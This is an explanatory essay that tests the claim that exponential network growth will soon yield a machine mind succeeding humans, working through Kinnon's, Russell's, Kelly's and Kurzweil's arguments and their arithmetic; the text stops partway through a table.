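# Does the exponential growth of networks mean that a machine successor to human minds is near?

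## The argument, its premises and its terms

Some writers have concluded from the Internet's decades of growth that it is on its way to becoming a mind. They argue that the Internet, like a brain, is a network with a great many simple parts, and that it is growing so quickly that it will before long have as many parts as a brain. At that point, they say, a non-biological mind will emerge from it and take over from ours. The argument belongs to a wider family of ideas called the "global brain", a term Peter Russell coined in the early 1980s. On this view, people and computers, joined by the Internet, form one thinking system or will come to form one. The argument from network growth also includes a forecast of when the new mind will emerge, or at least a claimed method for working it out, which belief in a global brain does not require.

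### Kinnon's argument

In a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many posts about AI, Peter Kinnon compared the Internet's estimated 2 billion users with the human brain's estimated 13 billion neurons, or nerve cells. He wrote that the Internet was only one order of magnitude (roughly a factor of ten) below the brain and was growing exponentially. He concluded that the next, non-biological phase of the evolution of life was "rather imminent" and that anyone could already watch it happening.

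The comment was posted under the account name Cognosium, and LessWrong lists the account's writings on a page titled *All of Cognosium's Comments + Replies*. It is attributed to Kinnon because he signed a nearly identical text on the website News-Medical. The date is also inferred. The comment appears under Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a post explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky helped to run, did not recommend a charity concerned with AI risk. Karnofsky published the post on 11 May 2012, so the comment is no older than that. Its exact day is unknown, but 2012 is the most likely year because a reply beneath it mentions 2015 as a future date.

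Kinnon acknowledged that his calculation was simplified and suggested some corrections. Not every user has a computer, so the 2 billion should perhaps be 200 million. But a transistor, the tiny switch used to build processors, may be a better analogue of a neuron, and the computers on the Internet contain far more than 2 billion transistors. A transistor, however, is either on or off, while a neuron can take several states. Kinnon did not combine these corrections into a new estimate. He said only that the Internet of the day might already be comparable to a human brain in processing power.

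When he restated the argument later, he gave the Internet "more than 3 billion" users and the brain "10 to 80 billion" neurons, and he called the expected result an "emergent non-biological cognitive entity". His first figures put the number of neurons at 6.5 times the number of users, while the new ones put it at roughly 3 to 27 times. The gap may therefore have been much wider than he first supposed, even though the Internet had gained another billion users.

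Writing as Cognosium in another comment, Kinnon predicted that the mind would arise as a new form of life that assembles itself "within decades", without anyone designing it. He commended Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who used exponential curves to argue that a "Singularity" (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) is coming, for drawing attention to the pattern. But he thought Kurzweil had missed the self-assembly, which Kinnon considered the main point. He compared the event to a phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing. He also thought that people had half surrendered already, since commerce and industry cannot now do without the network.

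Kinnon's forecast differs from most forecasts about AI because it relies on self-assembly. In his account, the successor arises from the growth of the Internet alone, without anyone having to invent it. If engineers in a laboratory built a superhuman machine next year, that would not show that he had been right about the Internet.

### The terms

A *node* is one unit of a network, and a *link* is a connection between two nodes. Both terms are vague until the unit is specified. In a brain, the nodes are neurons and the links are synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. On the Internet, a node might be a person, a computer or a web page, and a link might be a message channel or a hyperlink. In Kinnon's calculation, the nodes are people on one side and neurons on the other.

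*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage in each period, though people often use the phrase for anything that grows fast. Suppose a network of 2 billion users grows linearly, gaining 300 million users every year. It grows by 15% in the first year, but after ten years it has 5 billion users, and another 300 million is an increase of only 6%. If it had instead grown by 15% every year, it would have had about 8 billion users by then. The *doubling time* of an exponentially growing quantity is the fixed time it takes to double, which is about five years at 15% a year.

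A few years of data are not always enough to distinguish the two, or to distinguish exponential growth from a logistic curve, which starts out much the same and later flattens.

The *threshold claim* is that a network becomes a mind once it passes a certain number of nodes or links. A *successor* is a non-biological intelligence that takes over from humans as the leading cognitive agent on Earth. A successor must therefore be much more than a mind. A network that could think about as well as one person would not have taken over from the some eight billion people who can already do that.

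### Four premises

Kinnon moves from his two numbers to his conclusion in a couple of sentences. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. **Growth.** The network grows exponentially and will go on doing so until it reaches the threshold.
2. **Size.** The number of parts in a human brain sets the threshold.
3. **Mind.** A network that passes the threshold becomes a mind.
4. **Succession.** That mind supersedes humans.

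The conclusion that a successor will arrive soon needs all of these premises. If growth slows, the network may never reach the threshold, or may take centuries to do so. If the brain's count does not set the threshold, there may still be one, but nobody can say where, so the forecast has no date. If a network can pass the brain's count without becoming a mind, the date marks only when the network's count matches the brain's. And if a mind emerges from the network without displacing people, they remain in charge and it is not their successor.

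The size premise and the mind premise are easily confused because the threshold claim involves both. Someone could accept that networks become minds at some number of nodes but deny that we can infer that number from the human brain when the network is made of quite different parts. Brains did not evolve to have the fewest neurons needed for thinking, and a person with an Internet connection is not a neuron. Each of the 2 billion users has a whole brain, so if one counts the neurons in users' heads, the network was larger than any single brain as soon as it connected two people.

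A reader can also find each of the four premises plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion, because the argument needs all four to be true. Suppose a sympathetic reader gives the growth premise a probability of 70%, and gives each later premise 70% assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

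### Dating the threshold

Grant for the moment that growth stays exponential and that something in the brain sets the threshold. When does the network get there? A quantity that starts at its present size and doubles once every doubling time will, after *t* years, have reached

size after *t* years = present size × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

Set the left side equal to the threshold and solve for *t*:

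**years to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / present size)**

The logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings. If the threshold is eight times the present size, the network must double three times to reach it, since log2(8) is 3. With a doubling time of five years, that takes fifteen years.

Now put in Kinnon's figures, with a doubling time of five years for the sake of the example. From 2 billion to 13 billion is a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings, which takes about 13.5 years. Counting from the middle of 2012, that is the end of 2025. But the usual estimate for the whole human brain is now 86 billion neurons, and with that threshold the network needs 5.4 doublings, or about 27 years. Perhaps the parts that matter are not neurons at all but synapses, of which a brain has something like 10^14 (a hundred thousand billion). Then the network needs 15.6 doublings and the wait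 is about 78 years. The doubling time matters just as much, because it multiplies the whole result:

| Threshold, starting from 2 billion | Doublings needed | Doubling every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion (Kinnon's neurons) | 2.7 | 5 years | 13.5 years | 27 years |
| 86 billion (neurons, usual estimate) | 5.4 | 11 years | 27 years | 54 years |
| 10^14 (synapses) | 15.6 | 31 years | 78 years | 156 years |

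With exponential growth, even a large error in the threshold adds relatively little to the wait. If the true number is ten times higher than expected, the wait grows by only 3.3 doublings, or about seventeen years in the example. A writer who trusts the growth premise may therefore not be greatly troubled by a dispute over how many neurons there are. But each extra doubling extends the time during which the percentage growth rate must not fall, and fifteen doublings without a fall is a lot to assume.

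Exponential growth reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, but not enough to make "near-term" a stable result, as Kinnon's own corrections show. Cutting the 2 billion users tenfold, as he suggested, leaves 200 million nodes. The Internet then needs six doublings to reach 13 billion, which takes 30 years instead of 13.5. Counting transistors instead eliminates the wait. A desktop processor of 2012 had about a billion of them, so a hundred machines held more transistors than a brain has neurons, and a hundred thousand held about as many as it has synapses. By that count the Internet had passed the threshold years before Kinnon wrote, so either a mind had already emerged unnoticed or passing the threshold does not produce one. His remaining correction, that neurons have more states than transistors, would have to raise the threshold by many orders of magnitude to bring the date back into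 the near future, and he gave no basis for any particular figure.

The example also compares synapses, which are links, with users, who are nodes. A consistent comparison would count the links between users, and the result depends on whether one counts possible links or actual ones. Among 2 billion people there are about 2 × 10^18 possible pairs, twenty thousand times the number of synapses in a brain, so by that count the network is already far past the threshold. But if each person is in regular contact with a hundred others, there are only about 10^11 actual links. That is a thousandth of the brain's number, and reaching the threshold would take another ten doublings, or fifty years.

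The version that yields the nearest date has a simpler problem, which is that it requires 13 billion Internet users, more than the population of the world. A reply to Cognosium immediately pointed this out, when the population was 7 billion, and advised looking for where the curve must level off. The population is now a little over 8 billion, still well short of 13 billion. Starting from 2 billion users, two doublings would put everyone alive online, including infants, and the remaining 0.7 of a doubling would require five billion more people than exist. If the threshold is 86 billion neurons, the number of users will never reach it.

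Devices can outnumber people, so it is natural to count them instead. Kinnon's argument might still work, but his arithmetic would not, because devices have a different starting number and doubling time. A forecast that starts with people and ends with devices joins two different curves. The comparison also loses its original appeal, which was that people online can think, because many of the devices are things like parking meters and door locks.

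Finally, the formula gives a date for when the network would have as many nodes as one brain has neurons, but the conclusion is about a successor. If a successor needed as many nodes as all eight billion people have neurons, the network would have to double another 33 times after matching one brain, which would take about 165 years in the example. A successor may well need far fewer nodes. Without a premise about how many it needs, the argument can date only the point at which a succession might begin to be thinkable, not the succession itself.

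### Who rejects which premise

Critics of this argument and related ones reject different parts of it. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil, denies that exponential growth can last in practice. Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, is also skeptical of Kurzweil's habit of finding exponential curves everywhere, but he does not object to succession and would salute witty and original machines if they made humans obsolete. The science journalist John Horgan disputes the step from growth to mind. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he recalls answering Kurzweil's charts at a 2008 conference by saying that nobody knows how brains make minds. Global-brain theorists who count people among the working parts of the system can accept an emerging mind and still reject a non-biological successor. According to the reply to Cognosium, most people on LessWrong who worry about a Singularity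 mean an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. These people can reject the growth, size and mind premises in the form Kinnon needs and still expect a successor.

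## The case that a large enough network becomes a mind

A network can have abilities that none of its nodes has. For example, a brain can recognise a face, though none of its neurons can do so alone. Scientists call such abilities *emergent*. People who accept the mind premise reason that thinking emerged from a large network of cells, so it may emerge again from a large network of people or machines. They disagree about what the network would need besides size.

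### Russell's ten billion

Peter Russell, who coined the term "global brain", argued in a 1982 book that evolution reaches a new level of organisation when about 10 billion (10^10) units become tightly but flexibly coupled. His examples were a simple cell, which has about 10 billion atoms, and the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain, which has about 10 billion neurons. He expected the world's population to level off near the same figure. According to PCI's *The Global Brain*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book on the website of the musical *Peace Child*, he thought the next level might emerge at 8 billion people, or not until 11 billion. The population passed 8 billion in 2022, so it is now within his range.

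Russell based his threshold of 10 billion on only two cases, the cell and the brain, and the figure depends on what he counted in each. He left out the water in the cell, as Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) point out in a footnote to *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*. The bacterium *E. coli* contains some 40 billion water molecules of three atoms each, so counting the water raises the total from 10 billion atoms to about 130 billion. In the brain he counted only the cortex, while the whole brain has about 86 billion neurons. The two totals are still fairly close if one counts everything, but the threshold would then be about 100 billion, and demographers do not expect the human population to get anywhere near that.

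The pattern also doesn't hold at every level. Multicellular animals are surely a new level of organisation compared with single cells, yet the roundworm *C. elegans* has only about a thousand cells. Russell's own examples of social superorganisms include beehives and flocks of birds, and the largest flock he mentions had 150 million members.

Some collections, such as bacterial colonies, have also passed the threshold without turning into anything new. Van Till, a later follower of Russell, treats 10 billion as a minimum in *Ten Billion Treshold for Evolutionary Leaps in Cooperation Capacity*. He also remarks that a bacterial colony a few square centimetres in size contains hundreds of billions of interconnected bacteria, which is many times that minimum.

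Russell warned that 10 billion neurons, even with trillions of connections, need not produce consciousness. He thought the parts must also be diverse and well organised. He also thought the global brain might never form without a change in human consciousness, to be reached partly through meditation, and much of the second half of his book is about that change.

Russell compares humanity to the brain of a fetus in *Towards a Global Brain*. Starting eight weeks after conception, the number of neurons grows by many millions an hour. Five weeks later this growth slows sharply, and the brain then develops mainly by linking the neurons it already has. Russell thinks humanity is going through the same change, since population growth is slowing while telecommunications spread. This gives him an answer to the objection that growth curves level off, because on his account the number of nodes should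 level off and only the links have to keep multiplying.

### Four conditions instead of a number

Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a physicist, and Cathleen Barczys, who had written her doctoral thesis on human brain waves, kept Russell's idea of a threshold but made it depend on four things:

- the number of nodes
- the number of links per node
- the type of link
- the level of activity

They predicted that a worldwide network of people and computers would change suddenly once it passed the threshold, becoming a "Global Brain" able to process information at a higher level than any individual can. They left open whether it would also be conscious.

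A condition about activity is a clear improvement on Russell's number because it can at least begin to explain why a person under deep anaesthesia is not thinking. That person has as many neurons as before and practically the same synapses, so a threshold based only on the number of neurons cannot account for the difference.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys's version of the mind premise is more plausible than Russell's, but unlike his, it cannot support a forecast, because they give no values for their conditions. They say only that the network needs enough nodes and "the right kind" of links. They add that the answer depends on which brain is meant, since sea slugs have brains too. A network with better links might also need fewer nodes.

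To work out what the Global Brain would be like, they matched parts of the brain with parts of the Internet that do similar jobs. A user at a workstation corresponds to the body of a neuron, which adds up incoming signals and fires if they are strong enough. Cables and satellite links correspond to the fibres that carry signals in and out, and a packet of data to a signal crossing a synapse. They admit that the analogy is imperfect. One important difference is that each node of the network includes a person, so if the network solves a hard problem, one of its users may have solved it.

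Their figures for the brain are also inconsistent. They give the cortex 10^10 neurons and up to 10^18 synaptic connections, but they also write that each neuron receives input from 10^4 to 10^5 others. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^14 to 10^15 connections, so by their own figures 10^18 is at least a thousand times too high. Using 10^18 as the threshold would add ten doublings to the wait.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys then listed the signs they expected to see. Groups of users would become active together when an event concerned them, much as a group of neurons responds together to a stimulus it has learned. Different regions would specialise in different functions. The network would acquire an associative memory, in which a small cue retrieves a lot of related material, and the links of the early World Wide Web were already beginning to provide one. Computer simulations might even serve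 some of the functions of dreaming, by exposing models of the world that give obviously wrong results so that people could concentrate on better ones.

Most of these signs would appear in any busy communication network, whether or not it was becoming a brain. The most distinctive sign is brief synchronous activity. In a brain, neurons that are far apart sometimes oscillate in step for about a tenth of a second. According to a hypothesis current at the time, this binds separate features, such as a train's outline and movement, into a single perception. Mayer-Kress and Barczys therefore predicted that brief synchronous activity would appear in the Internet as the Global Brain developed.

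But they concede that it is not clear what would count as synchronous activity on the Internet. It might mean that usage curves rise and fall together, or that the same ideas turn up in several places at once. One of their examples is the cracking of RSA-129, a cryptography problem that people had thought unsolvable. Some 600 volunteers from more than 20 countries worked on it for eight months, together with students at MIT. This was an impressive joint effort, but people can plan one without a global brain to coordinate them.

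Synchrony can also have an outside cause. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski wrote in *Times Higher Education* that Internet traffic falls when the sun sets and increases when it rises. Millions of users are active at the same time because they sleep at the same time. Synchrony would be a convincing sign of a mind only if daylight, news and planned projects did not explain it, and Mayer-Kress and Barczys do not describe such a case.

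Their comparison of speeds is easier to check. In the mid-1990s a packet took about 70 milliseconds to travel from Urbana, Illinois, to Berkeley and back, about 300 to a site in Germany and about 500 to one in Japan. They expected the worldwide figure to fall towards a limit of about 150 milliseconds, set by the speed of light. They put the round trip between two neurons at about 25 milliseconds for one common brain rhythm. A planetary brain could therefore not synchronise as quickly as ours, however good its cables. That does not rule out a mind, since nobody has shown that a mind must run at human speed.

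### Networks that wake up and networks that learn

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". He thought that the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was progressing faster than any of the other projects he listed for amplifying human intelligence, and that it might lead to the Singularity first.

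Vinge's evidence was that system administrators relied on USENET, an early discussion network, to keep their machines running. He thought that without it, the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity. This is good evidence that a network makes its users more capable, but much weaker evidence that the network itself can become a mind. Vinge does not describe how that would happen.

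Vinge also described a future in which no machine becomes a mind. Some participants at a 1992 workshop had suggested that a single neuron computes far more than most people believe. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge wrote that computers might then become very powerful but stop improving, because people could not automate the design of ever more complex ones. So although he expected a Singularity, he thought the outcome depended on how much a single neuron computes, which cannot be determined by counting neurons.

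Sejnowski was impressed by the Internet's scale but more cautious about whether it would become conscious. When the Internet was 37 years old, he judged that its communication capacity was approaching that of the cortex and that the two stored comparable amounts of data. He wondered whether the Internet might already be aware of itself. But he added that we do not even know whether some other animals are conscious in the way we are, so it is hard to see how anyone would find out whether the Internet is.

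Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, hoped for a "global Web mind". Kinnon expected a mind that nobody designs, but Goertzel expected one to evolve from programs written for the purpose. His book on the subject describes software called Webmind, designed to start the process, according to a summary on the *Peter Russell* page of the online library organism.earth.

In 1996, Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen made a more specific proposal to address the problem that the Web had a memory but could not learn. Heylighen explains in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002) that hyperlinks connect related pages much as associations connect ideas, but they stay as their authors left them. In a brain, associations that are used often grow stronger and neglected ones fade. Neuroscientists describe this with Hebb's rule, under which the connection between two neurons strengthens if they become active in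 close succession.

Heylighen and Bollen applied the same rule to web pages. If one user visits two pages within a short time, the software adds weight to the hyperlink between them, or creates a link if there was none. Each page displays only the links whose weight exceeds a minimum, so links that few people use may disappear. Suppose many readers start at a page about Brussels, pass through a general page about transport and end at a tram timetable. After enough visits, the Brussels page gains a direct link to the timetable.

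They added a simple form of thinking. A program acting for a user "activates" the pages that match the user's interests, then passes the activation along the links in proportion to their weights. This lets the program find a relevant page that contains none of the user's search words.

The learning rule does not depend on the size of the Web. It would work on a thousand pages, and without it a trillion pages would be only a bigger static memory. If Heylighen is right about what the Web lacked, anyone estimating how near the global brain is should look at the network's learning rules, because the number of pages will not help.

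However, this rule just records which pages people read close together. Online shops use similar information to recommend books, and the recommendations are often good. But a strong link shows only that the same readers were interested in both pages, so the network can't use it to determine whether either page is true.

### Kelly's inventory

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, called the whole network the "One Machine" and expected it to become a single thinking computer the size of the planet. In *Dimensions of the One Machine*, Kelly (2007) tried to measure it, starting with its transistors. Its 1.2 billion personal computers had about 100 million transistors each, or 1.2 × 10^17 together. Servers, phones and hand-held devices brought the total to about 1.7 × 10^17. He estimated that the human brain has 10^11 neurons and concluded that the Machine had five orders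 of magnitude more transistors than a brain has neurons. By his own figures, the difference is six orders of magnitude, or about 1.7 million transistors for every neuron.

He then compared hyperlinks with synapses. The Web had 20 billion searchable pages with an average of 62 links each. It had about 900 billion more that search engines could not reach, such as pages behind passwords, and Kelly assumed that these had the same average. That gave him about 55 trillion links. The searchable pages account for about 1.2 trillion of them, so nearly 98% of the total depends on his assumption.

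He quoted between 10^11 and 10^14 synapses for the brain and concluded that the Machine was "in the same neighborhood". The lower figure is too low, because the brain has 10^11 neurons and each has thousands of synapses. The Web had roughly half as many links as the brain has synapses if the upper figure is used.

Kelly proposed to rate the Machine at one "Human Brain", and forecast from there that it would overtake the processing power of all humanity between 2020 and 2040. Counting transistors would rate it at more than a million brains, and counting links would rate it at about half of one. Kelly does not explain why he chose a figure close to the link count. The choice matters to the forecast because a factor of a million is about 20 doublings.

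Kelly's figures also allow a rough test of the activity condition that Mayer-Kress and Barczys proposed. He reported that people clicked on links 520,000 times a second. Spread over 55 trillion links, that averages one click per link about every three years, whereas a neuron in the cortex fires roughly once a second. The clicks are very uneven, with popular links getting far more than their share, so most of the links he counted were hardly used.

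### Kelly's four levels

Kelly later tried to restate the idea as a claim that evidence could refute. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, an essay written in or after October 2008, he distinguished four levels and attached a prediction to each. He treated the levels as stages with soft boundaries, and had a hunch that the Machine had passed through levels I and II and was entering level III.

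| Level | Kelly's prediction | What else could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| I. Manufactured superorganism | The Machine will keep growing, its data flows will follow daily usage, and its power use per kilogram will approach that of a living organism | Companies install more equipment, and people sleep at night |
| II. Autonomous superorganism | Within a decade there will be more traffic patterns that look alike at every scale, more stabilising feedback and more self-managing traffic | Engineers automate the network, and files vary greatly in size |
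| III. Autonomous and smart | It will learn more languages, answer more questions, anticipate more of our actions, handle more money and become harder to turn off | Companies improve their products |
| IV. Autonomous and conscious | It will develop an active, controlling map of itself and a sense of "otherness" | Routing software maintains part of such a map, but a sense of "otherness" has no obvious ordinary cause |

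Kelly deserves credit for making predictions, but those for the lower levels barely test his hypothesis. At level II, he suggested that internet traffic might indicate autonomy because it looks similar over short and long periods, with bursts inside larger bursts. Traffic does have this pattern, but the pattern also appears when many independent transfers share a line and a few of them are enormously larger than the rest. Finding more of it would therefore be little evidence that the network governs itself.

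Level III has a similar weakness. Online services now handle more languages and answer more questions, but the people at Google and Amazon worked hard to bring that about, and would have done so whether or not their machines were part of a superorganism. Kelly himself describes the result as a hybrid, half humanity and half computer chip, so he does not credit the chips alone.

The prediction for level IV is more daring and much harder to test. Kelly suggested disturbing the Machine's map of itself to see whether the rest of the Machine was disturbed too. But routers, the devices that direct traffic, already store tables of how to reach other parts of the network, and corrupting these tables sends traffic astray. By that test, the Internet has represented itself to some degree for decades, yet few people would call it conscious.

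He also mentioned a study of some 300 million packets in which about 5% of the malformed ones had no known origin. He wrote that one of these might be a signal that the network had created by itself. It might also be an untraced fault, the more usual explanation for broken data.

### Does power outrun size?

Kelly was optimistic about dates partly because he thought the Machine could gain power faster than the computers in it. The computers were improving and growing in number, and the connections between them were multiplying even faster. Two well-known rules about networks seem to support him.

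Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, argued that the value of a network grows with the number of pairs of members who could communicate. Among *n* members there are

**n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs,**

because each member can pair up with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. For large networks the result is close to half of *n*², so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the value. David Reed, a computer scientist, argued that networks also allow people to form groups. There are 2^*n* possible groups, if one includes the empty group and the groups of one, because each member can be either in or out. Every new member therefore doubles the number.

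If thinking power also followed Metcalfe's rule, the network would not match a brain any sooner, because the brain is a network too and the same rule would apply to it. A network of *n* nodes would match a brain of *N* neurons when *n*² equals *N*², which is when *n* equals *N*.

The choice of rule matters only after the network has matched one brain. If power is proportional to size, the network would still have to double in size 33 times to match humanity. Under Metcalfe's rule it would have to double half as many times, and under Reed's rule it would need only 33 more nodes. Reed's rule cannot be a guide to thinking power, because it implies that an Internet equal to one person would overtake all of humanity once another few dozen people signed up.

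Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected in 2005 that the rules are wrong even about value, because they treat every possible connection as equally valuable. Most people care a great deal about a few contacts and very little about most of the others. If your most valuable contact is worth 1 to you, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then your contacts in a network of *n* people are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1) in total, which is roughly the logarithm of *n*. The same is true for each of the *n* people, so the value of the whole network is proportional to *n* log *n*.

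| Members | Possible pairs (Metcalfe) | Groups of two or more (Reed) | n log n (Odlyzko and Tilly, natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 23 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 60 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 148 |

For large networks, *n* log *n* grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. When a network goes from 2 billion to 4 billion users, its value quadruples under Metcalfe's rule but rises by a factor of about 2.06 under *n* log *n*.

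Odlyzko and Tilly also pointed out that companies with large networks have often refused to connect with small ones or have demanded payment. By Metcalfe's rule, if a network of 10 million people connects to one of 1 million, both sides gain the same amount, because each of the 10 million gets 1 million new contacts and each of the 1 million gets 10 million. The larger company should therefore be as keen to connect as the smaller one. Its reluctance makes sense if value grows as *n* log *n*, because the smaller network then gains more.

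Later tests on company data have given Metcalfe's law more support. In 2013 Metcalfe found that Facebook's revenue, his measure of its value, fitted the square of its number of users, *n*. Two years later Zhang, Liu and Xu, in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, reported that *n*² fitted the figures for both companies better than *n* log *n* or 2^*n*.

But revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to the number of connections. Facebook reported that between 2014 and 2021 its monthly users roughly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.9 billion, while its yearly revenue rose from about $12 billion to about $118 billion. Under Metcalfe's rule, revenue would have risen a little over fourfold, but it rose more than ninefold. The company had become much better at selling advertisements, and it also had Instagram. A close fit over a few years is therefore weak evidence that connections created the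 value.

These rules describe what a network is worth to its members. A telephone network becomes more useful as more people join, but nobody thinks it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who uses Metcalfe's rule to support the mind premise has to explain why intelligence should grow with usefulness, and Kelly does not.

Metcalfe and Reed also count possible links, while a brain works only with those that exist. Sejnowski puts the chance that any two neurons in the cortex are directly connected at less than one in a million. With 10^10 neurons, there are about 5 × 10^19 possible pairs, so fewer than 5 × 10^13 are directly connected. The number of actual links also need not grow with the square of the number of nodes. If each new node adds about as many links as each old one has, doubling the nodes only doubles the links.

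A sparse network can still be well connected, which is one reason brains can do without the missing links. Mayer-Kress and Barczys illustrate this with a search for the one person in the world who knows the answer to some question. If everyone knows a hundred people, and no two people know the same ones, five steps are enough to reach 100^5 people, or 10 billion. If everyone knows only ten, it takes ten steps. Real acquaintances overlap, so the search may take longer, and it can fail. As they point out, a physicist who never talks to engineers would not know that the person with the answer might work just down the hall.

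## The case that technological growth keeps accelerating

A network of people stops growing when no one is left to join. Ray Kurzweil accepts this but still expects machines to surpass us soon, because he sees the Internet's growth as one instance of a wider pattern. He thinks that whenever one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He calls this the *law of accelerating returns*.

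### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds the law up in five steps:

1. People use the tools of one generation to make the next. For example, engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones.
2. Since the tools keep improving, the rate of progress rises too.
3. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people invest more in it, which speeds it up again.
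4. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it exhausts its potential.
5. Engineers then switch to a new method, and growth continues.

Suppose each method increases computing per dollar a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it stops improving. If each method lasts twenty years and the next is ready when it ends, computing per dollar doubles every two years on average, and the curve drawn over all the S-curves is exponential. If each method achieves this gain faster than the one before, growth is faster than exponential.

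Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. By his account this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five methods in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019.

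The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curve. In his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil asked whether Lanier really thought that some device of 1901 offered more computing for the money than those of 2001. None did, but that shows only that computing became cheaper. The claim that the growth rate itself rose depends much more on which early machines Kurzweil included.

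He also gives a simple model of why the rate should rise. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

**yearly gain in W = constant × V**

Knowledge then grows by a fixed percentage a year, and so does computing power. If spending on computers, *N*, is growing exponentially as well, the gain becomes

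**yearly gain in W = constant × N × V**

The percentage growth rate is now proportional to *N*, so it grows exponentially too. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. It does follow from his assumptions, but his printed solution is wrong because it puts the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly.

The model assumes that twice the computing power yields twice the new knowledge, however much people already know. If each advance instead makes the next one proportionally harder to find, knowledge grows only linearly under constant spending. Whether returns diminish has to be determined from data, because the model assumes that they don't.

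### The Internet as an exhibit

Kurzweil used the Internet to show how exponential growth can surprise people. By his account, the network grew from 20,000 nodes (here, host computers) to 80,000 in two years during the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside it noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. He plotted the host count on an ordinary scale, where the Internet seems to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s, and on a logarithmic scale, where the growth is visible years earlier. Kurzweil (2006) also listed data traffic and Internet backbone capacity among the measures of communications that grow exponentially.

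Kurzweil blames the surprise on what he calls the "intuitive linear" view. Over a short period an exponential curve looks almost straight, so people assume the current speed of change will continue. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gives the example of biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it. At that speed the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if output doubles every year, it is finished in the fourteenth year.

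In another example, a Nobel laureate had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that this was about right at today's rate of progress, but that the rate doubles every decade, so a century's progress would take only 25 years. He seems to have credited each decade with the rate reached at its end, which gives 20 years' worth of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. If the rate rises smoothly, it takes 30 years. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress" in nanomachines, whereas everyone agrees on what a fraction of a genome is.

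Counts of nodes turned out to be poor evidence for the law. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) cited the slowing growth in Internet users as evidence against Kurzweil. In a reply printed after the chapter, Kurzweil wrote that "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate" and that a basic measure of communications would be bits, or bits per dollar.

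That answer is reasonable, but it excludes the series that Kinnon needs. If the law covers only the capacity and price of information technology, it gives no reason to expect the number of users to grow exponentially. The host count that Kurzweil himself used in 2001 does not measure bits either. Anyone who wants to use his law in the argument from network growth must therefore restate the threshold in calculations or bits and explain why a mind should appear at that value.

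### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to be powerful enough to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and personal computers by about 2020. He expected adequate software models to follow by the mid-2020s. He therefore predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, by the end of the 2020s.

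He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical discussion of his forecasts, quotes a broader version of the first prediction: that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do." If that includes physical work such as repairing a boiler, it is a much harder standard than conversation.

Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a calculation about computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which is his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, it buys a billion times that amount. He expected machines to match humanity's total in the early 2030s but did not count that as the Singularity, so the 2045 date depends on his choice of a threshold about a billion times higher.

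His dates also depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. In 2001 he fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data:

**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for the year 2000. He estimated that one brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Ten billion brains would therefore perform 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. The table compares the dates he took from the formula with the dates that result if the doubling time stays fixed after 2000.

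| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula, with ever shorter doublings | 2023 | 2049 |
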